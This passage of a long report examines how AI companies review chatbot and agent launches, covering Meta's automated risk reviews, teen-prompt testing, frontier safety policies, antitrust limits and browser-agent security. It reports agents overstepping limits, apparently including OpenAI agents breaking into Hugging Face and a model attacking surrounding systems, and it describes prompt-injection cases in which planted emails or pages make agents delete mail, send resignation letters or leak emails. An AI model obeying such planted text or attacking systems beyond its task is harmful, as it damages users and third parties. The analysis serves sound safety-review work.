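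These tests also concern models more than users. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, which invited outside researchers to examine its next models in December 2024, gave examples that included scheming, the automation of AI research and the misuse of agents, but none dealt with what a lonely 14-year-old might ask. The company has since set up a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being. Their advice comes closer to context review, but their power over a launch is unknown.

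### Google since 2023

Google's ethics reviews of products were still largely voluntary in April 2023. Seven months later, Tulsee Doshi of Google told a US Senate forum that the company applied an ethics review process to its AI products and that generative AI was "no exception". Doshi also said Google had "significantly expanded" its reviews of early projects (*Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*, 2023).

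Doshi said that hundreds of Google employees with varied backgrounds had volunteered to try to make Bard break the company's rules before release. Testers also looked for answers that made Bard sound like a person, and Google responded by restricting its use of "I". This counts as context review because it concerns what users will believe about Bard. Using volunteers provides many testers quickly and cheaply, but a group of Google employees includes no children and few people who find technology confusing.

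The statement is consistent with what Google's employees had told Bloomberg, because a company can have an elaborate review process, expand it and still let product teams decide whether to use it. Doshi did not tell the senators that a team must pass the review before launching, and it is unknown whether a consumer assistant must do so now.

### Meta's "instant decision"

Until 2025, a product team at Meta needed approval from risk assessors before it could release an update to the company's billions of users. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", the term used in an internal slide. According to Allyn and Bond, an AI system identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has done so. People review a project only if the team decides they should, for instance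 because it involves a new kind of risk or the team wants more advice.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program.

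The internal documents cast doubt on the first of these defences because they show that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A former employee told Allyn and Bond that speeding up reviews seemed "almost self-defeating", since outside scrutiny of each new product regularly found problems that Meta should have taken more seriously. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, accepted that automation could streamline reviews but warned that their quality would suffer if Meta automated too much.

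A questionnaire is also a poor tool for finding a danger that nobody on the team has thought of. If engineers describe a companion as entertainment for adults, the software will assess it as that. A human assessor can ask what happens when a 13-year-old opens it. Software could check for this too, and will probably get better at it as models improve, but only if Meta designs it to treat the team's answers as possibly wrong or incomplete.

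The value of Meta's audits depends on how many decisions the auditors check. Suppose software decides 27,000 of 30,000 reviews in a year and overlooks a serious risk in one of every 1,000 it decides, or 27 in total. If auditors check a random 1% of the software's decisions, there is about a 76% chance that they will miss all 27 mistakes. They would do better to check every decision about chatbots and teenagers, and fewer of those about menu changes.

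Meta put the new process into effect in spring 2025. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reports that in October the company cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, the same week it cut roughly 600 in its AI division. In the memo announcing the cuts, Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the program, called the old reviews "bespoke, manual" and the new process more consistent.

By 2026, Protti was describing a process in which AI makes a first pass and experts check its work. That sounds more cautious than the process on the 2025 slide, in which most teams got a decision without any person reviewing the project. Either Meta has put people back into the process, or Protti was describing the same process more reassuringly. It is unknown whether the software does worse than people did, but people did not set a high standard, since they approved the rulebook that allowed "sensual" conversations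 with children.

Meta may have kept more human review for users in the European Union than for Americans. According to an internal announcement, decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with its headquarters in Ireland. Allyn and Bond connect this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content.

### Testing chatbots with teenagers' questions

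A Meta project called Cannes is strong evidence that companies can test an assistant with enough realistic users before launch, although companies sometimes suggest that no one can. Meta used the project to test other companies' chatbots. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises a WIRED investigation of it. Hundreds of contractors working for a firm called Covalen created accounts with birth dates that made the users appear under 18. They sent questions and images to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. In one round, which ended in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still running in April 2026.

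One spreadsheet held 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. In one, a contractor wrote as a pregnant 13-year-old looking for pills. In another, a girl wanted to hide an eating disorder from her parents. A context review of My AI in February 2023 needed questions like these, sent to the finished product from a teenager's account.

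If the contractors divided the 45,000 prompts evenly, each chatbot received 15,000, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in every 5,000 such prompts. The test is less informative if most prompts were single questions, because chatbots often drop their limits only in a long exchange, as Meta's own did. The contractors were also adults imagining what a teenager would write, so they could be wrong about the wording and about what a real teenager would do with the answer.

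Meta called the work "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it does not train its models on rivals' answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence and looked at a sample of the prompts, said that a long project using "dummy accounts masquerading as children" fell outside the usual standard, and that safety could become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". All three companies forbid such testing in their terms of service, and none had agreed to it. Google said it had checked Gemini's answers and that they followed its policies.

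The work also troubled the people who did it. Some feared they might be generating or storing illegal images of abuse, though two lawyers who saw examples thought the material was not illegal. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one former worker told WIRED, "I've seen a lot of things I wish I hadn't."

Most of these objections do not apply when a company tests its own assistant, because it breaks nobody's terms, deceives nobody and gains no secrets. The work still harms the testers, and the company would have to limit how long anyone does it, offer support and take legal advice about images. Ticong suggests that learning when other systems refuse and when they direct a user to help could make Meta's own chatbots safer.

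Meta was able to run such tests on its own products, and did so in June 2025. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports failure rates of "up to 67%" in those tests, which suggests that 67% was the worst result rather than the usual one. A company cannot see whether a rival skipped a review, but it can examine the rival's product after launch, as Meta did through Cannes, paying hundreds of people to do the work.

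### Whether reviewers can object

Review does little good if reviewers risk their jobs by objecting. In 2023, Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had closed off teams working on new AI features from their colleagues and tightened the rules of mailing lists where people used to voice doubts. Insurance Journal reports that Google said the aim was to reduce toxicity, while several employees saw an attempt to police speech. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, left Google in February 2023 over what he called its refusal to deal with ethical problems directly.

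On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak to an outside safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

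OpenAI answered the next day that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the company did not give a more specific reason.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator that once had little time with o3. OpenAI had since brought METR in to investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

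Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have had a sound reason, since a company has to protect some secrets even from trusted testers, and METR's investigation concerned a security breach. A company can also enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against employees who are a nuisance. Neither side has said that the dispute was about a consumer product launch, so it is only indirect evidence about launch reviews.

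OpenAI's contracts already prevent outside testers from publishing without approval, so frank conversations with employees are one of the main ways testers learn where to look. Whoever is right, an employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job will probably say less in all conversations with testers. OpenAI could make staff less afraid to talk, without revealing secrets, by publishing the rule it says the three broke, with examples of what staff may tell a tester.

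Microsoft revised its whistleblower policy in the year to mid-2026 to cover concerns about AI, but the number of people who have used it and the results are unknown. At Meta, safety staff who kept arguing after Mark Zuckerberg's veto partly won.

### What held near a deadline

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence of a review body delaying a launch. His committee at OpenAI reports to the nonprofit, its chair is not allowed to sit on the company's board, and it can reject a model that has passed every formal test. Google's reviewers, who could only advise, did not delay Bard.

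Fixed requirements seem to have survived better than general ones. When Google relaxed its standard for fairness that winter, it kept the required score for child safety at 100%. An executive in a hurry can argue that a product is fair enough, but would find it harder to argue that a score of 97% meets a requirement of 100%. Someone independent of the product team should choose the questions for such a test.

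Limiting a release to the people the company has tested it with, as Microsoft did with Copilot Health, may be the easiest review practice to keep near a deadline, because the launch can still go ahead on the planned day. Microsoft is the only example, and nothing suggests that a rival was pressuring it to launch quickly. The same limit would cost a messaging app that earns its money from teenagers much more.

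Legal duties had less effect before launch than one might expect. The UK's requirement for a data protection impact assessment did not delay My AI, and Snap produced a good assessment only nine months after the launch, once the Information Commissioner's Office had intervened.

Several procedures failed before the review stage, when someone decided whether a review was needed. Google's product teams could often skip ethics review, and Microsoft did not take the Indian trial to the joint board. If Murati is right, Altman gave her a false reason for not sending a model to OpenAI's board. Meta now lets the team that wants to launch a project decide whether a person should review it. A company could fix this problem with little effort by giving reviewers the full list of planned launches and trials and letting them choose which to examine.

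## Can one company wait, or is law needed?

A company that gives its reviewers real authority can take it away when a rival pulls ahead. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written down how they would respond to a less careful rival. Their promises concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, not advice to teenagers, but they show how careful each company is willing to be when its rivals are not.

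### Promises that depend on rivals

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release models with certain dangerous abilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less.

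OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Two companies that both followed this clause could not push each other into weakening their safeguards, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. A third company without such a rule could still push both into weakening theirs. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the third company's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 51% and still be more protective, provided it judged that this made little difference to the overall risk. The duty to announce the change may be the most valuable condition, since outsiders seldom learn that a company has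 weakened a review.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

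Anthropic's main reason, which OpenAI also gives, is that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

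When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the federal government had done little about safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. These are serious difficulties, and a company's promise does not protect people if the company cannot keep it.

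Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It makes no firm promise for a close race against a careless rival, the situation the racing view describes, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing". This policy resembles the version of the two-firm game in which a firm should review only if it expects its rival to do so. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

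Neither document covers consumer assistants in much detail. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, which did not fit its criteria, from the framework and said it would address persuasion and users' emotional well-being in other ways. A company could therefore follow its safety framework fully and still launch a companion chatbot that nobody had tested with teenagers' questions.

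The argument about rivals is also weaker for an assistant in a messaging app. A model that helps people make biological weapons endangers everybody, including the customers of careful companies, whereas a chatbot's bad advice mostly harms its own users. Suppose an unreviewed assistant would harm 1,000 teenagers during the two months a review would take. If 200 of them would suffer the same harm from a rival's assistant while they waited, delaying the launch would still spare the other 800.

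A company that takes precautions alone may also lose less than it fears. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons "unilaterally and at reasonable costs". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a careful company can also lead others to improve. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. But while job candidates can read a published framework, they can't see how long a company spent testing its chatbot with 13-year-olds in mind, so a company that wants credit for a context review would have to publish it.

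### Agreeing to wait together

Companies that do not want to wait alone could agree to wait together. The legal obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin.

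Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they do object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint (Huamani, 2026). They also don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, 2026).

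Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a deal, and these claims are only allegations. But even if the suit fails, it gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep executives out of private talks about launch dates.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Several suggested that companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for an opinion before carrying it out. One warned of "a long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

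In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case, the society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement to delay chatbots because rivalry makes them unsafe would face the same objection.

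Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation this allows. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the authorities to define "safe harbors", kinds of safety cooperation they would not challenge. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies are already freer to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

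Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down also protects whichever company is ahead.

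Companies that make consumer assistants could together write a set of questions that teenagers might ask, while each tests its own product and decides for itself when to launch. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation might manage such work under existing law. A shared test would make review cheaper and would stop a company from saying that it had not thought of the danger. It would not remove the reward for launching first. Only an agreement on timing would do that, and such an agreement carries the greatest legal risk.

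### Bard and Meta AI in Europe

The European Union is a test of whether a legal duty can make a company wait despite competition from rivals. Google and Meta launched assistants there later than in the United States, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened. The commission supervises both companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin.

| | Bard | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
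| **United States** | 21 March 2023 | September 2023 |
| **United Kingdom** | 21 March 2023 | October 2024 |
| **European Union** | 13 July 2023 | March 2025 |
| **What the Irish regulator wanted** | A data protection impact assessment and supporting documents | A pause in plans to train models on adults' public posts |
| **What was different in the EU** | Clearer privacy information, more control for users, and a report to the regulator after three months | Text chat only at first, from a model that Meta said it had not trained on EU users' data |

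Google opened Bard in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. It planned to launch there in mid-June, but postponed by about a month after the Irish commission told Politico that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment. In total, the European launch came 114 days after the American one. Google may have had other reasons for leaving the EU until later, but language alone does not explain the delay, since Bard already worked in English and could have opened in Ireland.

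Britain had almost the same data protection law as the EU, yet Bard launched there on the same day as in the United States, and the law did not delay Snap's My AI either. So the duty to write an assessment did not by itself ensure time for review. In the EU, there was time to review Bard because a regulator noticed the planned launch and said publicly that the paperwork was missing.

The extra months did little to establish whether the assistants gave suitable answers. The publicly known requests and most of the changes concerned personal data. Europeans probably got a better Bard in July than they would have in March, but mainly because Google had been improving it with users elsewhere. American and British users were in effect the first stage of the release. That benefit would disappear if every country waited.

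Meta's delay is harder to interpret. In June 2024, Meta said it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product without training on their posts, and it postponed launching Meta AI there. Nine months later it launched a limited version without that training, so the regulator's request had not made a launch impossible, and part of the delay was Meta's choice. The delay also did not lead Meta to find the faults in its chatbots' conversations with teenagers, which reporters were still documenting in the United States in early 2025.

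The delay does not seem to have ruined Meta's chances either. In May 2025, two months after the European launch, Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. Many of them may simply have come across it in WhatsApp or Instagram, but having those existing users is what lets the owner of a large platform launch late.

European law may also be why Meta planned to keep decisions about EU products under its Irish office when it automated reviews elsewhere.

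### Which laws require which review

Several laws now require a company to assess or publish something about an AI product, but few require a context review before launch.

| Law | What the company must examine or do | Is it tied to a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK's version | Assess high-risk uses of personal data, in their context | Yes, before the processing starts |
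| Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Assess a large platform's effects on rights, children and well-being, among other risks | Yes, before features likely to have a critical effect; otherwise yearly |
| New York's and California's companion chatbot laws of 2025 | Tell users they are talking to a machine; have a procedure for talk of suicide | No assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model | Yes, by the time of release |
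| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No separate context review |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Meet similar duties; commission independent audits from 2028 | Audits are yearly |

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a context review. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. They must consider foreseeable harm to children and to people's physical and mental well-being, and reduce the risks they find. This would cover a chatbot that a social network offers to teenagers. However, a feature must be assessed before launch only if it is likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks, and the company initially decides whether it is. The dispute over Grok's image editing arose only after the pictures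 had spread. A chatbot on its own website is covered only if it qualifies as a large platform or search engine itself.

The GDPR covers many more companies and also provides for a real wait. Under Article 36, a company that has to consult the regulator about a high remaining risk may wait up to eight weeks for a reply, or 14 in complex cases. Eight weeks is about as long as Snap took to go from the idea of My AI to its launch. But the company rates the risk itself, so it can avoid the wait by rating the risk "medium". The UK's regulator, the ICO, found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult because it accepted that Snap's "high" rating for teenagers was a mistake.

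The companion chatbot laws directly regulate what users experience. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires similar reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. These rules would cover some of the worst failures, but a company can comply without checking how its chatbot would answer a 13-year-old who wants to hide the smell of alcohol.

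The frontier laws focus on severe risks from the most capable models. California's law covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons or a system that escapes control. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent audits of such developers.

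Anthropic and GovAI both point out that companies' own frameworks helped to shape these laws. This may explain why the laws and the frameworks have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the Californian law and an EU code of practice, does include "harmful manipulation", but defines it mainly by examples such as election interference and influence operations. So a companion that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it would not obviously count.

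Penalties also differ greatly. Failing to carry out a required assessment under the GDPR can cost a company up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €10 million if that is higher. The fine for a first violation of New York's law is at most $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Amodei's plan would let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

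### What mandatory review would cost

Delaying a launch harms users as well as companies. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a system speeds up medical research, people could die because it was delayed by months. Delaying a chatbot that suggests gifts and recipes does much less harm, particularly when people can use another one in the meantime. A law that imposed the same delay on both would be hard to defend.

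Critics also argue that mandatory review protects large companies from small ones. When Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of locking in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation, comparing the plan to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugmakers could never enter the market.

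The cost of compliance is a problem for small companies. A $200,000 review costs 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $2 million. The frontier laws largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers. That exemption makes sense for catastrophic risks if only large companies can build the most dangerous models, but it makes less sense for companion chatbots, because a small company can rent a capable model and offer it to children within weeks. For these products, a law could base the depth of the review on the number of young users instead of the company's revenue.

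In the United States, companies also face different rules in different states. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), from a campaign group that favours less regulation, objects that a few states could set the standard for the whole country. It calls for federal law to override state AI laws while Congress develops a national framework. A single standard would be simpler, but overriding state laws first would leave users with less protection until Congress acted.

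Mandatory review can also become mere form-filling, as seems to have happened at Snap. Reading every assessment would require a regulator to have a large staff and might delay harmless products, but companies would be more likely to submit empty assessments if they knew that nobody read them. The regulator could read the assessments for assistants aimed at children and a random sample of the rest.

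A narrower duty would be less burdensome. The law could bar a company from offering an assistant to under-18s until it had tested the finished product with questions teenagers are likely to ask and given the results to a regulator. Adults could still have the assistant on the planned day. Every competitor would face the same rule, so none would lose teenage users to a rival that had skipped the test. The company would need to know which users were under 18, which is difficult and means collecting more personal data. Snap and Meta, however, already held ages for many of the teenagers their chatbots answered badly.

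## Do the lessons apply to AI agents?

A teenager who gets bad advice from a chatbot still has to act on it, but an AI agent takes the action itself. It may hold the user's passwords, read pages written by strangers and send money before anyone notices a mistake. Yet companies launch agents under much the same conditions as the chatbots of 2023, which makes much of what happened then still relevant.

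### What carries over from chatbots

Agents can also reach a huge existing audience at once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced a web browser with ChatGPT built in, available that day to free and paying users worldwide, at first only on Macs. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that Atlas would close on 9 August 2026 and that its agent would move into ChatGPT's desktop app. Many people will open that app for the chatbot and come across the agent, much as Snapchat's users came across My AI while looking for their friends.

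Companies can also still test one thing and launch another. OpenAI acknowledged that Atlas brought new risks, because its agent could use websites where the user was already logged in. But as evidence of testing, it cited the system card (a document on a system's tests and risks) for ChatGPT agent, which it had launched three months earlier. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the announcement gave too little detail about Atlas's own defences. He found more in a post that OpenAI's security chief published a day later.

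An agent's setting can greatly change its behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it during a difficult security exercise. The rate of attacks could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. That setting made the model safer, but an inbox full of strangers' emails makes it more dangerous. Testing the model alone would mislead reviewers in both cases.

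OpenAI does seem to have learned one lesson from chatbots. It let parents turn off the agent from the day Atlas launched, while Snap took almost a year to let parents turn off My AI.

### What changes when an assistant can act

Agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that the agent obeys them instead of the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test email that seemed to come from an employer and told the reader to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent obeyed a planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

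Rare faults matter more when someone is looking for them. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 100,000, users come across it only by chance. An attacker who finds an equally rare fault in an agent can send the email that triggers it to a million people. Samples of ordinary use reveal little about this danger, so a review needs skilled people who try to break the product. The review can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change, because attackers invent new methods. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

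An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by pursuing its task too hard. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says that giving a system a goal does not give it permission to do whatever might help achieve that goal. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, adds that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group of them will behave. For example, a reviewer who has watched a shopping agent bargain with a human seller does not know what will happen when the seller is also an agent.

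### An assistant with access to email and payments

Suppose a company plans to launch an assistant that can read and send email and pay from the user's bank account. A user asks it to pay any bills in the inbox that are due. One email is a fraudster's copy of a plumber's invoice, with different bank details. A review designed for a chatbot might check whether the assistant explains invoices correctly and politely. For an agent, the context review has to add at least the following.

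| Subject | What reviewers need to find out | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the assistant can do more than the task requires | Separate permission to read, send and pay, with a daily spending limit |
| Confirmation | Whether the user sees enough to recognise a fraud | A warning that the payee is new and that the bank details came from an email |
| Reversal | What the user can still undo an hour or a day later | A day's delay on first payments to a new payee |
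| Third parties | Who else could lose money, privacy or work | No forwarding of other people's messages without approval |
| Reporting | Whether the assistant's summary matches what it did | A log that the assistant cannot alter |

Strict permissions can make an agent useless. OpenAI recommended using Atlas's agent without logging in to websites where possible, which works for comparing train times but not for reading email. It also advised against broad requests, such as asking the agent to review emails and "take whatever action is needed". A request to pay any bills that are due is nearly as broad, and it is exactly the kind of task people would want an agent to do. Reviewers should assume that users will ignore this advice, as many of My AI's users presumably ignored Snap's notice about sensitive information.

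Confirmation requests work only if people read them. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask before they complete a purchase or send an email. In an invented example, a user who is asked twice a day might check nine requests in ten properly, while a user who is asked 50 times a day might check only one in ten. A fraudulent payment would then go through 90% of the time instead of 10%. A review could measure the real rates by planting false invoices among volunteers' bills.

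Reviewers should give most attention to actions that are hard to undo, even if they are uncommon. The user can delete a bad draft, but a sent email is already in someone else's inbox, and a bank may be unable to recover a transfer to a fraudster. Some of the people affected have never used the assistant. If it pays a fraudster posing as a plumber, the real plumber goes unpaid, and a friend who once wrote to the user about an illness may have that message forwarded to a stranger. A data protection impact assessment should cover the friend's privacy, but it has little to do with the plumber's money.

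### Three browser agents and their first users

Three companies released agents for ordinary web browsing within four months in 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, made a browser called Comet, and OpenAI made one called Atlas. Anthropic made an extension for Google's Chrome browser.

| | Comet | Claude for Chrome | ChatGPT Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First release** | 9 July 2025, to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list | August 2025, to 1,000 subscribers on Anthropic's Max plan | 21 October 2025, to free and paying Mac users; agent for paying users only |
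| **Later steps** | Free to everyone from 2 October 2025 | All Max subscribers in November 2025; every paid plan in December 2025, still as a beta; general release in 2026 | Closed in August 2026; agent moved into the ChatGPT app |
| **Attack success before safeguards** | No comparable figure | 23.6% | None in the launch post |
| **Attack success after safeguards** | No comparable figure | 11.2% | None in the launch post or the December update |
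| **Warnings to users** | Unknown | Start with trusted sites; avoid financial, legal and medical ones | Safeguards "will not stop every attack"; limit access and watch the agent |

Anthropic published the most and started with the fewest users. It tested 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, and about one attack in nine still succeeded after it added safeguards. Willison (2025) called this "a catastrophic failure rate", which is fair for an agent that works unsupervised, as it did in the test. By default, however, users in the pilot had to confirm risky actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked financial sites.

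A small release also limits the harm from a weak defence. If each of the 1,000 users in Anthropic's pilot had met one attack that succeeded 11.2% of the time, about 112 would have been harmed. A launch to a million users with much better protection, where the attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time, would have harmed about 14,000.

Perplexity also released Comet in stages and widened access after about three months, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But it chose its first users largely by what they would pay. People who spend $200 a month on an AI subscription may well keep more valuable information in their accounts than the average user, so they are a questionable group to expose first.

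Perplexity paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) shows how planted web pages could make Comet collect a user's emails and send them to an attacker. Perplexity's head of security said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes another weakness, which the audit appears to have missed. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet did not separate the user's request from the page's text, so an attacker could put commands in the page. Brave makes a competing browser and has an interest in such findings, but other engineers could repeat its test.

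OpenAI launched Atlas 19 days after Perplexity made Comet free, which is consistent with a race. The timing does not show that OpenAI cut its review, because it must have been building Atlas for much longer than 19 days. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that a company could wait despite the competition. It noted in August that competing browser agents were "already emerging", but it kept its pilot small and took about three months to open it to all Max subscribers. Atlas, which had the widest first release of the three, closed within ten months.

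### What an attack-success rate measures

Anthropic has since reported more tests, most recently in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The results show how much a published percentage depends on which attacks are tested.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
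| 2026, the same attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

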